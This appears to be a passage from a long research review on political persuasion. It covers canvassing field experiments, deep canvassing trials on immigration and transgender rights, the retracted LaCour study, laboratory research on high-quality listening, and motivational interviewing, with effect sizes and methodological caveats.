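In the third case, Working America redirected its canvassers in Ohio in 2016 to visit the voters its earlier experiment had identified as most persuadable, and support for the Democratic presidential candidate rose by about 2.75 points among those reached. This estimate comes from comparing changes over time between voters whom canvassers did and did not contact, which is weaker evidence than random assignment. In a short summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman say that such targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting based on polling and intuition.

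Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes. Even if they are real, two of them came from printed material, so they are better evidence about choosing the right voters and issue than about conversation.

Contact also seems to work better where voters have no party label to follow. Working America's canvass before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. The estimated effect in the last week of the campaign was about nine points, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

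Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear, though the interval for the average in the table includes zero. A recorded call in one primary gained 0.4 points (−0.8 to 1.6). The evidence is firmer for ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question directly. Twelve estimates for letters range from −0.25 to 2.8 points, and five for programmes that combined calls and visits range from 3.0 to 6.3. This is the best sign in the 49 experiments that talking to voters persuades them more than writing to them. But the two sets come from different campaigns on different questions, and the estimates for letters include households that threw the letters away.

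### France in 2012 and Wisconsin in 2008

The largest persuasion experiment on canvassing suggests the opposite. Pons (2018), in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, studied François Hollande's campaign for the French presidency, in which activists knocked on five million doors. Pons randomly chose which precincts, the areas where officials count and report votes, the canvassers would visit. The sample was 4,674 precincts with 5.02 million voters, according to *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised evaluations.

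The visits did not change turnout, but they raised Hollande's share of the vote in the first round. In the second, they accounted for a quarter of his winning margin of just over three points, or less than one point. The effect on the households visited was larger, since the canvassers reached only part of the electorate. The effect persisted in later elections, unlike the gains in Ohio.

Pons was the campaign's field director, according to Quartz's *Can you change someone’s politics by talking to them for five minutes?*. That gave him an interest in the result, but random assignment and official vote counts left him little room to influence it. The official counts also rule out bias from survey dropout. Using official counts probably does not explain why the French result differs from the American ones, because Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of −0.02 points in US experiments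 that also randomised by precinct.

The setting is a more likely explanation. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Pons said that canvassing was fairly new in France and that people were very surprised to find a campaigner at the door. He thought the visits had won over undecided people who would have voted anyway. The first round also had several candidates on the left, so some voters could switch to Hollande without changing sides, much as in an American primary. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

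The French study also did not compare visits with letters or recorded calls in the same precincts. The talks usually lasted three to five minutes, so the result shows that a brief visit from a stranger can change a vote in a national election. It is unknown how much of the effect came from the conversation and how much from the surprise of the visit.

*Unresponsive, Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) tested visits, calls and letters in Wisconsin during the 2008 presidential campaign and reported that the visits may have backfired. Kalla and Broockman put the effect of a visit at −9.4 points among people reached, with an interval from −19.8 to 1.0. They put the effect of calls at 7.5 points (−7.0 to 22.0) and of letters at 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.3).

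Infrequent voters whom the canvassers had visited were also less likely to answer the follow-up survey, so the survey may overstate or understate the loss of support, depending on whether those who dropped out were mainly supporters or opponents.

A 9.4-point drop would be serious, but the interval includes zero, and the 29 estimates near general elections vary no more than chance would produce. The study is therefore better evidence that a visit can fail to help than that visits usually do harm.

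### How responsive a scripted visit is

A scripted visit is personal, but the canvasser may respond very little to what the voter says. Working America's canvassers followed roughly the same outline in each study. They asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate she would choose that day, and introduced their organisation as independent of the parties. They then explained the candidates' records on the issue she had named.

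The voter's first answer decided the topic, which makes the visit more responsive than a leaflet. After that, the canvasser delivered material that staff had researched and written in advance. The outline has no step for asking why the voter holds her view or for answering an objection. Canvassers may have improvised, but the study measured only what voters thought afterwards, so it can't show whether the more flexible canvassers persuaded more people.

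The near-zero average effect in general elections is strong evidence about this kind of visit, in which a stranger spends a few minutes presenting a prepared case, but much weaker evidence about a conversation in which the persuader works with the voter's own reasons. The rigid script can't be the whole reason these visits failed in general elections, because canvassers from the same organisation, using the same general approach, moved many votes in the Philadelphia primary.

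A campaign can compare channels to learn the effects of a visit, a call or a letter. The comparison can't isolate the effect of responsiveness, because a visit also differs from a letter in length, audience and the attention it gets. Even estimates limited to the people reached cover different groups, since people who answer calls from unknown numbers may not be the same people who answer the door.

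A direct test would send the same canvassers to similar voters for the same number of minutes, letting them answer objections in half the visits and holding them to the script in the other half. The phone experiments on turnout come closest to this design, and none of the comparisons of vote choice uses it. Longer visits in which canvasser and voter exchange personal stories are less scripted, but they also differ in length and tone.

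## Deep canvassing and the exchange of personal stories

Deep canvassing is an extended doorstep or telephone conversation in which canvasser and voter exchange personal stories without judgement. In trials on immigration and transgender rights, it shifted opinion slightly, and much of the change lasted for months. One of these trials also compared the conversation with and without the stories, which tests what makes a visit persuasive more directly than most research on ordinary campaign visits does.

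### A conversation at the door

The Leadership LAB, a programme of the Los Angeles LGBT Center, developed deep canvassing, and other groups have since adapted it. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, tested a version about immigration. The canvasser knocks unannounced and asks the voter how he feels about a policy, such as legal status for immigrants who came illegally as children. His answer is the first rating. If he opposes the policy because he thinks immigrants take jobs, she asks him to say more, asks what he sees on the other side of the question, and shows no disapproval of anything he says. On an ordinary visit, she would reply with a prepared argument.

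She then tells him about an immigrant she knows, or about herself if she is one, and asks about his own experience with immigrants. Next she asks him to describe a time when someone showed him compassion he badly needed. He might recall a foreman who kept him on the payroll while his wife was ill. The canvasser asks what that meant to him and lets him work out how it might relate to the policy. She waits until then to correct common misconceptions and give her own reasons for supporting the policy. She finishes by returning to the opening question and asking whether his view has changed, and why.

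The groups in the immigration study spent about six weeks trying out prompts on voters outside the experiment. They dropped a question about a time the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers felt it did less to help voters understand immigrants' experience.

Kalla and Broockman base their case for stories on psychological research into why people resist persuasion. Someone who yields to an argument has to admit that he was wrong, and may feel manipulated. Arguments are also easy to answer. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs. A story contains no explicit claim to rebut, and a voter has less reason to defend his view when the canvasser does not condemn him. The canvasser's questions may also lead him to argue the other side in his own words, which psychologists call self-persuasion. The Assembly,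 a North Carolina news outlet, quotes Dave Fleischer, the founder of the Leadership LAB, as recalling that people remembered only that the canvassers were nice and what they had told the canvassers.

### The study that *Science* retracted

The first prominent evidence for the method was fraudulent. In 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, who had run the New Haven turnout experiment with Alan Gerber. They reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser greatly improved voters' feelings towards gay people, and that the change lasted more than a year.

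David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired LaCour and Green's study and planned to extend it. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) describes how they became suspicious. LaCour and Green had reported that more than 12% of the voters they invited joined their survey and that they re-interviewed nearly 90% of those who joined. When Broockman and Kalla launched a pilot in May 2015, far fewer people responded. They called the survey firm they believed had done the original work, and the firm said it had never heard of the project.

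Broockman and colleagues then examined the published data. One question asked people to rate gay men and lesbians on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The ratings from LaCour's supposed volunteers in Los Angeles County had the same distribution as those in a 2012 national survey. Between LaCour's surveys, the ratings changed by amounts that fitted a bell curve perfectly, with no outliers among thousands of people. Voters whom the canvassers had reached also held the same opinions as voters they had missed, which rarely happens in a real experiment. Broockman and colleagues showed that anyone could produce nearly identical data by drawing a random sample from the national survey and adding random noise.

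Green asked *Science* on 19 May to retract the paper, and the journal did so on 28 May. According to PBS, LaCour denied the accusations but said he could not disprove them because the original data no longer existed. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that LaCour did admit to inventing $793,000 in research grants.

### The Miami trial

The retraction left the method without evidence for or against it. Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own trial in June 2015 and published it in *Science* the next year. Miami-Dade County had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and the Leadership LAB and a local organisation, SAVE, wanted to prevent a backlash. Broockman and Kalla invited 68,378 registered voters to what looked like an unrelated online survey, and 1,825 of them, or 2.7%, completed it. A computer assigned half of them to a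 deep-canvassing conversation of about ten minutes and half to a placebo conversation about recycling. The 56 canvassers reached 501 people, who received further surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later.

People who had the longer conversation rated transgender people about 10 points higher on the feeling thermometer than the placebo group. This gap is larger than the average rise in Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The treated group was still more accepting after three months, when 385 of the 501 participants answered the survey. Registered Republicans and Democrats both became more accepting.

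The evidence on support for the law is less secure. In the first two surveys, the canvassed and placebo groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition from the third survey on. With the definition added, support was 0.36 points higher in the canvassed group on a seven-point scale. They registered the new wording before running the third survey, but the effect on support for the law still depends on a question they rewrote after two null results. Participants then watched an advertisement against such laws, which lowered support in both groups without closing the gap.

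Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) presents the Miami trial as evidence that the 2014 claim was correct after all. The trial does support the general claim that a short conversation can have a lasting effect. But it concerned a different group, and canvassers who were not transgender also changed voters' opinions, whereas the 2014 paper had attributed the effect to conversations with gay canvassers. The Miami conversation also included a definition, a video with arguments on both sides and several kinds of story, so the trial could not show which of these mattered.

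### Arguments with and without stories

Kalla and Broockman designed their 2020 study to answer part of that question. It consists of three experiments in seven places in the United States, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, including those who had only a placebo conversation. In the first experiment, canvassers in Tennessee and two California counties spoke to voters about unauthorized immigrants in the months before the 2018 midterm elections. A computer assigned each voter to the full conversation, a shorter version with the arguments and corrections but no exchange of stories, or a placebo of about one minute.

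The table gives effects on an overall index of attitudes, averaged over all follow-up surveys, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.08 would move a person from the middle of the control group past about three more people in every hundred. The first effect column covers everyone who came to the door or phone and confirmed who they were, including those who ended the conversation immediately. The second covers only people who gave the canvasser a first rating.

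| Conversation | Average length | Effect among all who answered | Effect among those who gave a rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miami trial, transgender people | about 10 minutes | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigration, stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigration, arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, exchanged stories and video | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 0.10 |
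| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, exchanged stories by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The conversation with arguments alone had no detectable effect, and the difference between its result and that of the full conversation was statistically significant. In the full version, the average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. Strong support for legal status for immigrants who came as children and finished high school in the United States rose by 4.7 percentage points. The share of policies that people supported at all rose by only 2.2 points, a borderline significant change, so part of the effect probably came from mild supporters becoming strong ones.

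The effect on policy opinions fell from 0.11 standard deviations in the first survey to 0.08 in the last, which people completed about four and a half months after the visit on average. Nearly three quarters of the effect remained, although President Trump was campaigning against immigration for much of that time. Coppock reported that a third to a half of the effect of a one-way message remains after ten days. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Kalla and Broockman first measured the effect at least four days after the visit, when some of it may already have faded.

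The full conversation also lasted more than twice as long as the shorter version, so the extra six minutes may explain part of the difference in their effects. Kalla and Broockman reply that any filler would have introduced another difference between the conversations, and that longer conversations did no better in their second experiment. The second point is weak, because the conversations in that experiment differed by less than three minutes and the estimated difference in their effects was imprecise. The first point is fair, but a comparison group that spent the extra time on more arguments or friendly talk would still have helped to show whether the stories caused the difference.

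### Video and telephone

The second experiment, in four cities in 2016, tested whether voters and canvassers need to tell their own stories. In one group, canvassers were to exchange personal stories with voters and show them a smartphone video in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet until other customers intervened. In another group, they were to show and discuss the video without telling a personal story or asking for one. Canvassers mostly followed these instructions. Voters told a story of their own in 69% of conversations in the first group and 12% in the second.

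The two versions had effects of the same size, as the table shows, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. Both effects persisted after the researchers showed participants an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys.

This result is important for comparing dialogue with one-way messages because the video story at the centre of the conversation was itself a one-way message, but a canvasser was there to ask what the voter thought of it and listen without judgement. No group watched the video without a canvasser, so the result doesn't show how much the canvasser added.

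The third experiment moved the conversation to the telephone, without a video. It reduced prejudice, though the effect among everyone who answered was half as large as at the door. The effect on policy opinions was very small, and only the average over both follow-up surveys was statistically significant. Among people who stayed long enough to give a first rating, the effect on prejudice was 0.08 (last column of the table), close to the 0.10 at the door. Much of the difference in the overall effect seems to come from people who hung up before the conversation began.

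### Hearing a story and telling one

*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separates three kinds of personal story that earlier trials had combined. In analogic perspective-taking, voters recall an experience of their own that resembles the other group's, such as a time when people judged them for being different. In vicarious perspective-giving, they talk about the experience of somebody they know in that group. In perspective-getting, they hear about the experience of a member of the group.

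Three field experiments and a survey experiment supported perspective-getting, which means hearing about the experiences of someone from another group. This fits the video experiment, in which most voters told no story of their own. It also fits a later experiment that varied listening and storytelling separately and showed that hearing a story about an undocumented immigrant durably reduced prejudice.

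The finding weakens one of the main reasons for expecting dialogue to outperform a broadcast. Someone has to ask voters about their own experiences, but a film or a letter can tell them another person's story. If hearing the story produces most of the effect, the conversation may mainly help by holding voters' attention and keeping them from feeling attacked. Kalla and Broockman had already suggested testing such stories in mass media, while noting that defensive reactions would be harder to limit in a broadcast.

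### Who took part

The people in these trials were unusually cooperative. For the immigration experiment, Kalla and Broockman invited 217,600 registered voters to the opening survey, and 7,870 (3.6%) answered. Canvassers reached 2,374 of these at the door, and 1,384 completed the last survey (58% of those reached and 0.6% of those invited). Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned people to groups after the opening survey and found no sign that one group dropped out more than another. The comparison between the groups is therefore sound, but the results apply to people willing to answer surveys and open the door to a stranger.

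People who stayed to the end were slightly older, whiter and more politically active than the voters on the original lists. When Kalla and Broockman weighted the answers to correct for such differences, the estimated effects usually grew a little. However, weighting can only correct for traits the researchers have data on. Voter lists do not record who enjoys talking to strangers, and such people may well be easier to persuade in conversation.

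None of the seven organisations had used deep canvassing before, and the canvassers in the immigration experiment, whose average age was 25, had no experience of such conversations. Their own background made little difference, since both immigrants and non-immigrants changed voters' minds about immigration. Before starting, the groups spent about two months on training and preparation, with help from the researchers and a specialist organisation called the New Conversation Initiative. Brock-Petroshius and Diebold (2026), in *The Collective Courage of Deep Canvassing*, likewise describe the work as a challenge that canvassers can meet with the support of a community.

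The organisers' experience may still matter. Later door-to-door conversations about transgender people were about half as effective as those in Miami, where the organisers had done such work for years. Kalla and Broockman had predicted that newer groups would do less well. The gap could also be due to chance, because the Miami trial was small and small trials often overestimate effects.

### Other issues and weaker results

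The two main subjects, immigration and transgender rights, both concern a group of people whose lives a canvasser can describe. Kalla and Broockman leave open whether the method would work on a subject such as climate change, where personal stories are harder to find. Personal stories also do not always persuade people. The early canvass about abortion found no persuasive effect, although The Assembly reports that campaigners in North Carolina have used deep canvassing on that issue.

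More recent evidence is mixed. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes* (2025) describes a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of conversations about reducing the number of people in jail. Half of the deep-canvassing conversations discussed racism against Black Americans in the criminal legal system, and the other half did not mention race. One week later, both versions had increased support for putting fewer people in jail, but the effects were less durable after people saw an opposing message, and after six months. In the trials on transgender people, by contrast, the effects survived an opposing advertisement. This difference suggests that persistence depends on the issue, so the three-quarters figure from the immigration experiment should not be taken as typical of the method.

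In *Pounding the Pavement*, Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary persuasive canvassing rather than deep canvassing and reported a possible backlash. Visits that argued against campaign finance reform may have strengthened voters' support for it. This result is consistent with the view that arguing with sceptical voters gives them a reason to defend their position, but the experiment did not compare the visits with a less argumentative version.

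### The cost of changing a mind

The immigration experiment gives a rough idea of how much labour the method needs. If support for a policy rises by 2.2 percentage points among people who answer the door, a group gains one supporter for every 45 conversations. At 11 minutes each, those conversations take a little over eight hours. At the experiment's contact rate of 30%, canvassers would have to try to reach about 150 people to have them. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the talking alone would cost about $165 per supporter. Walking, unanswered doors, training and supervision would probably make the total several times higher.

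Hewitt and colleagues used an estimate of $200 per net vote for television advertising, so deep canvassing probably costs more per person persuaded. The comparison is loose because a campaign values a vote more than a survey answer about immigration policy, but also values a change that lasts for months more than one that fades in days. The 2.2-point figure is uncertain, and the cost per supporter would be far higher if the true effect were near the lower end of its range. Kalla and Broockman also warn that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to shift public opinion noticeably. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the cost of door-to-door work as one reason for testing an automated version on social media.

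Advocates claim more than the trials support. An article in Common Dreams about the Deep Canvass Institute, which promotes the method, credits deep canvassing with affecting election results. Kalla and Broockman measured survey responses about policies and groups, and they list the effect on voting as an open question. They also do not know what would happen if both sides of a campaign used the method. The effects on policy views might cancel out, though Kalla and Broockman think the conversations could still leave people more tolerant of those who disagree with them.

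## High-quality listening

Deep canvassers listen to voters without judging them, but they also tell stories, so most of the canvassing trials can't isolate the effect of listening. In laboratory experiments by the psychologists Guy Itzchakov and Avraham Kluger, people who talk to a good listener end up with somewhat less extreme opinions, even though the listener never argues with them. In the most direct test of whether good listening also makes people easier to persuade, it did not make a persuader's story any more effective.

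High-quality listening is attentive, understanding and non-judgemental, and the speaker perceives it that way. A good listener keeps eye contact, asks follow-up questions and sums up what the speaker has said to check for misunderstandings, but does not have to agree. Leaflets and advertisements cannot do this, so listening is one plausible reason a conversation might persuade better than a one-way message.

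### From feeling heard to a less extreme view

The theory goes back to the psychologist Carl Rogers, who proposed in 1951 that a therapist's listening makes clients feel safe enough to notice conflicting ideas in themselves. In 2017, Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro applied the idea to people's opinions in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them*.

Suppose a driver who opposes the bus tax meets a campaigner. She expects him to contradict her, so she prepares to defend her view and mentions only points that support it. If he shows interest and doesn't criticise her, she worries less about the impression she is making. No longer needing to defend her view, she can examine it more closely, and she may remember how tired she is of driving her father to the hospital twice a week. She notices that her opinions about the bus line are inconsistent, but because nobody is pressing her to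 choose, she can accept this without feeling torn. She still opposes the tax, but less strongly.

Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) propose in *Listening to Understand* that good listening first creates a feeling of warmth and connection between the two people, and that this feeling makes the speaker willing to reflect on her own view.

The evidence for the order of these steps is weaker than the evidence that listening has some effect. The researchers randomly assigned the quality of the listening, but they measured warmth, reflection and opinions by questionnaire after the same conversation, so a speaker may report more reflection because her view has already softened. In the 2024 work, the statistical link to opinions held when warmth came before reflection and disappeared when the researchers reversed the order in the analysis. They treat this as some support for their sequence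 but acknowledge that they manipulated neither step.

The calming effect of listening is also less consistent than the theory requires. In *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, a collaborative study in which people talked about their character strengths, high-quality listening did not reduce anxiety, although it had in earlier experiments. That may be because the subject was already pleasant to discuss, or because the training improved listening only a little.

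### Mixed opinions and clear opinions

To measure how mixed an opinion is, Itzchakov and Kluger's group asks people to rate the good and bad sides of something separately, each from 0 to 10. If P is the strength of the positive view and N the strength of the negative one, then:

**extremity = |P − N|**

**objective ambivalence = (P + N) ÷ 2 − |P − N|**

A driver who rates a bus line's good points at 2 and its bad points at 8 has an extremity of 6 and an objective ambivalence of −1. If a good listener helps her think of more in its favour, and she raises her rating of the good points to 5, her extremity falls to 3 and her objective ambivalence rises to 3.5. Subjective ambivalence is a separate measure of how torn she feels.

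The four laboratory experiments in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them* showed that speakers with a good listener became more ambivalent and less extreme, and that for these speakers, having mixed views was less closely tied to feeling torn. The first two findings are nearly the same result because the formula for ambivalence includes extremity. In four of the five data sets the group published next, the two measures had correlations between −0.77 and −0.88.

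Those five experiments, published in 2018, examined attitude clarity, a person's sense of knowing what her own opinion is. The group distinguished this from correctness, her sense that the opinion is the right one. One experiment asked people to imagine a conversation, and the other four used live ones:

- Speakers talked for 15 minutes about a court ruling to either social work graduates, who had long training in listening, or business students, who listened as they normally would.
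- Students listened to each other while five computer screens behind the speaker flickered or stayed dark. Only the listener could see them.
- Listeners either gave the speaker their full attention or had to answer questions that arrived by text message every 90 seconds.
- The last experiment repeated the one with the screens, after the researchers had published their hypotheses and plans in advance.

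Across all five studies, better listening raised the clarity of speakers' attitudes by 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.62), controlling for attitude correctness, which barely changed. Speakers also became more willing to share their opinion with others, but no more eager to persuade them.

Good listening seems to make people's opinions both less extreme and clearer to them. These changes have conflicting implications for a persuader. A less extreme opinion looks easier to change, but earlier research by other psychologists has found that people resist persuasion more when their opinion is clear to them. Both changes can happen together because the driver may know exactly what she likes and dislikes about the bus line. In the 2018 data, clarity and objective ambivalence were almost uncorrelated. A campaigner who listens well may therefore leave her with milder objections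 that she understands better and is readier to repeat to her neighbours.

### Prejudice and open disagreement

In *Can high quality listening predict lower speakers' prejudiced attitudes?*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2020) had students describe to a researcher a group they were biased against. Some students had a good listener, who asked questions and acknowledged that the subject was hard to talk about, while others had an ordinary listener, who only nodded and murmured. Among 127 British students, those with the good listener later rated the group at 56 out of 100 on the feeling thermometer, compared with 47 for the others. But the researchers did not collect ratings before the conversation, and the students could choose a group that was easy to criticise.

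A second live experiment, with 236 Israeli students, removed both weaknesses. Each student rated five groups (Black people, homeless people, immigrants, gay people and transgender people), talked about the group they had rated lowest, and then rated it again. Ratings rose by 2.3 points with the good listener and fell by 3.0 points with the ordinary one. The difference between these changes is larger than chance would usually produce, but neither change was clearly different from zero. The experiment therefore can't show that good listening reduces prejudice, and good listening may only prevent a conversation about prejudice from making it worse.

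In the 2024 experiments, students wrote a short essay on a political question, then had a ten-minute video conversation with a listener who told them that he or she held the opposite view. The listener offered no counterarguments. Good listeners summarised what the speaker had said and showed interest in it. The comparison listeners gave little feedback and appeared distracted at least once.

Speakers with a good listener thought their opinions were closer to the listener's. This effect was 0.90 standard deviations in an experiment on universal basic income, in which the listener posed as another participant. Speakers' actual opinions moved much less. Among 195 students who discussed Covid vaccination cards, the extremity of opinions, measured as distance from the middle of a nine-point scale, fell by 0.37 points with the good listener and did not reliably change with the other listener.

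Average support for the cards did not differ between the two groups. A speaker who moves from 9 to 8 and one who moves from 1 to 2 both become less extreme, but their average stays the same. A campaign wants only one of these changes, and if it listens well to its own supporters, some of them may become less committed.

The table shows the effect of better listening in the live conversations, in standard deviations.

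| Subject and year | Comparison listener | Speakers | Outcome | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court ruling, 2018 | Untrained student | 98 | Clarity | 0.62 |
| Tax on junk food or compulsory volunteering, 2018 | Distracted by screens | 102 | Clarity | 0.59 |
| Basic income or compulsory volunteering, 2018 | Distracted by text messages | 112 | Clarity | 0.44 |
| Repeat of the screens experiment, 2018 | Distracted by screens | 186 | Clarity | 0.57 |
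| Prejudice, Britain, 2020 | Nodded and murmured | 127 | Warmth towards the group | 0.42 |
| Prejudice, Israel, 2020 | Nodded and murmured | 236 | Change in warmth | 0.27 |
| Vaccination cards, 2024 | Gave little feedback, seemed distracted | 195 | Extremity | −0.36 |

Researchers measured all these effects immediately after the conversation, and all the speakers were students. The figures for prejudice are larger than the 0.08 that Kalla and Broockman measured for deep canvassing about immigration, but theirs comes from surveys over several months. *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides* (2025) offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. People from several countries who held opposing attitudes took part in listening training, reported more self-insight and then showed some change in attitude. The study's design supports only a partly causal conclusion.

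### Listening before a story

None of the listeners in the laboratory studies tried to persuade anyone. The results support the claim that listening can change the speaker, at least briefly. Canvassers usually rely on a different claim, that listening makes what they say next more persuasive.

In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested this second claim. They suggest it might be true because a person who feels heard may think harder about the issue, become less defensive and form a better opinion of the persuader. They also argue that earlier researchers paid too little attention to reasons why listening might not help. The clarity experiments suggest one such reason, which is that a voter who has just explained her objections to an attentive stranger may know them better than before.

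Trained professional canvassers, working to the researchers' instructions, talked by video for about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorized immigration. A computer decided separately whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether she would practise high-quality, non-judgemental listening. This produced four kinds of conversation:

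| | High-quality listening | No high-quality listening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Story** | Both | Story only |
| **No story** | Listening only | Neither |

The two features varied independently, so the researchers could measure what each added. Comparing the two conversations with a story shows whether listening made the story work better. Participants answered questions immediately after the conversation and again five weeks later.

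The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on immigration policy, and the changes lasted. High-quality listening did much of what the theory predicts, since participants thought better of the canvasser and thought more about the issue, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

This result also weakens the earlier experimental case for listening as a persuasive tool. Much of that case rests on intermediate steps towards persuasion, such as warmth towards the listener and deeper reflection. Santoro and colleagues produced two such steps, but persuasion did not follow.

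The experiment was far larger than any of the laboratory studies. If the computer divided people equally, about 740 received high-quality listening and the same number did not. A comparison of that size would usually detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, about half the average effect on prejudice in the 2020 experiments. The test of whether listening strengthened the story's effect is less precise because it compares two differences. The researchers could therefore have missed a modest benefit.

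### Where listening might still help

The choice of topic may explain part of the result. Many Americans have already argued about immigration, whereas the 2020 researchers warned that their speakers may never have examined the biases they described. Someone who has already thought a question through may have few inconsistencies left to discover. However, the story still changed participants' opinions on immigration.

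The measured effect of good listening also depends on the comparison group. *‘Not feeling heard’ in health care*, a critical review, notes that listening experiments in communication research typically compare good listening with "normal" listening, which in the laboratory studies ranged from silent nodding to reading text messages. Such experiments may measure the harm done by a bad listener as much as the benefit of a good one. When 385 Israelis imagined a conversation in the 2020 work, their openness to changing their view averaged 3.35 out of 7 with a good listener, 2.86 with an ordinary one and 2.24 with a poor one, so the poor listener lowered openness slightly more than the good one raised it. A professional canvasser probably remains courteous even when she isn't practising high-quality listening. Participants in the 2025 experiment did notice the difference in listening, but the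 result does not show that a rude or inattentive persuader would do equally well.

The canvassers were also strangers who spoke with each participant only once. A friend or colleague who listens over several months might gain trust that a ten-minute conversation can't produce. This remains possible, but it can't explain why the laboratory and field results differ, since the laboratory listeners were mostly strangers too. Counsellors, who use reflective listening professionally, usually talk to people who have some reason to want to change.

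Everyone in the 2025 experiment had already agreed to a video conversation, so the result doesn't show whether listening draws people into a conversation or keeps them there. On a doorstep, a voter who feels lectured can close the door before the story begins. Listening might help, since the Israeli students in the 2020 work rated their wish to experience the same kind of listening again at 89 out of 100 after a good listener and 62 after an ordinary one.

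Even a small gain in the number of people who stay could matter to a campaign. Suppose, hypothetically, that a canvasser's story raises support by 3 points among those who hear it. If better listening raises the share of voters who stay long enough to hear it from 30% to 40%, the intention-to-treat effect rises from 0.9 to 1.2 points, although the story is no more persuasive. This assumes that the extra voters respond to the story as much as the others do. If they would otherwise have left because they disagreed strongly, the gain would probably be smaller.

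## Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The counsellor steers the conversation towards a goal, such as helping a client drink less, unlike the listeners in Itzchakov and Kluger's laboratory. Clients change their behaviour slightly more than people who get no treatment or only written material, but little or no more than people who get another kind of counselling.

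The psychologist William Miller described the method in 1983, after working with people who had alcohol problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. Counsellors now also use it for smoking, drug use, gambling, diet and exercise.

### Drawing out change talk

Miller and Rollnick start from the idea that most people with a harmful habit are ambivalent, seeing reasons to stop and reasons to carry on. Statements in favour of changing are "change talk", and those in favour of staying the same are "sustain talk". According to *Behavior change*, a 2026 review, a patient may hear an attack on his freedom to choose if a doctor lists the reasons to stop. The counsellor instead tries to get him to make the case for change himself.

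In motivational interviewing, the counsellor uses four main skills. She asks open questions, which the client can't answer with yes or no. She offers affirmations, which recognise his strengths or efforts, and reflections, which restate what he has said or seems to mean. From time to time she gives a summary.

In this invented exchange, a nurse talks with Martin, who drinks five beers most evenings. She begins with an open question: "How do you feel about your drinking these days?" Martin says that beer is how he unwinds and that he isn't going to give it up, which is sustain talk. He adds that he keeps snapping at his children in the mornings, which is change talk. The nurse reflects this back: "You'd like those mornings to go better." He agrees and says they did in January, when he drank only at weekends. "That can't have been easy, and you managed it," she says, which is an affirmation.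 She then summarizes both sides, saying that the beer helps him relax and he would miss it, but that he is short with his children the next day and has cut down before. She asks what he makes of that, and Martin says he might try keeping weeknights free again.

The nurse steered Martin without giving him advice. His first answer contained a reason to keep drinking and a reason to cut down, and she followed up only on the reason to cut down.

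### What clients say and what they do later

The theory behind the method has a technical part and a relational part. According to the technical part, the counsellor's skills produce more change talk and less sustain talk, and this shift leads the client to change. According to the relational part, clients change because the counsellor shows empathy and respects their right to decide.

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, tested both parts by combining 36 studies of 3,025 clients in total, most of whom had problems with alcohol or drugs. Coders classified what counsellors and clients said in sessions averaging 42 minutes, and researchers then followed the clients' behaviour. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. In the last four rows, a negative figure means that clients later had less of the problem behaviour.

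| Link | Correlation | As predicted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counsellor's use of the skills and amount of change talk | 0.55 | Yes |
| Counsellor's use of the skills and amount of sustain talk | 0.40 | No, the theory predicts less |
| Confronting, warning or unasked-for advice, and amount of sustain talk | 0.16 | Yes |
| Share of the counsellor's behaviour that fits the method, and change talk as a share of the client's talk about change | 0.11 | Yes |
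| Amount of change talk and later problem behaviour | −0.01 | No |
| Amount of sustain talk and later problem behaviour | 0.19 | Yes |
| Change talk as a share of the client's talk about change, and later problem behaviour | −0.16 | Yes |
| Counsellor's empathy and later problem behaviour | −0.04 | No reliable link |

Counsellors who used motivational interviewing skills more often also heard more from clients both for changing ("change talk") and against it, partly because longer sessions leave more time for the skills and for client talk. The balance still shifted slightly towards change talk.

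The evidence only partly supports the idea that people are persuaded by reasons they voice themselves. Clients who gave many reasons for change did no better than clients who gave few. Those who gave many reasons against it did worse, and those whose reasons for change outweighed their reasons against it did somewhat better. Giving fewer reasons against change may therefore matter more than giving more reasons for it.

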